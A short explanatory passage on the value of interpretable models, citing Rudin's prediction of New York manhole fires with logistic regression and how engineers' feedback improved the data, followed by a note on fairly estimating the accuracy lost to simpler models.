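Being able to read a model can also lead to better predictions. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. Power engineers could understand the simpler model, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved overall accuracy.

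This benefit depends on having someone with the time and knowledge to examine the model. An organisation can have experts examine a small model first, correct the faults they find in the data, and then train both kinds of model again. The remaining gap is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to the size limit.
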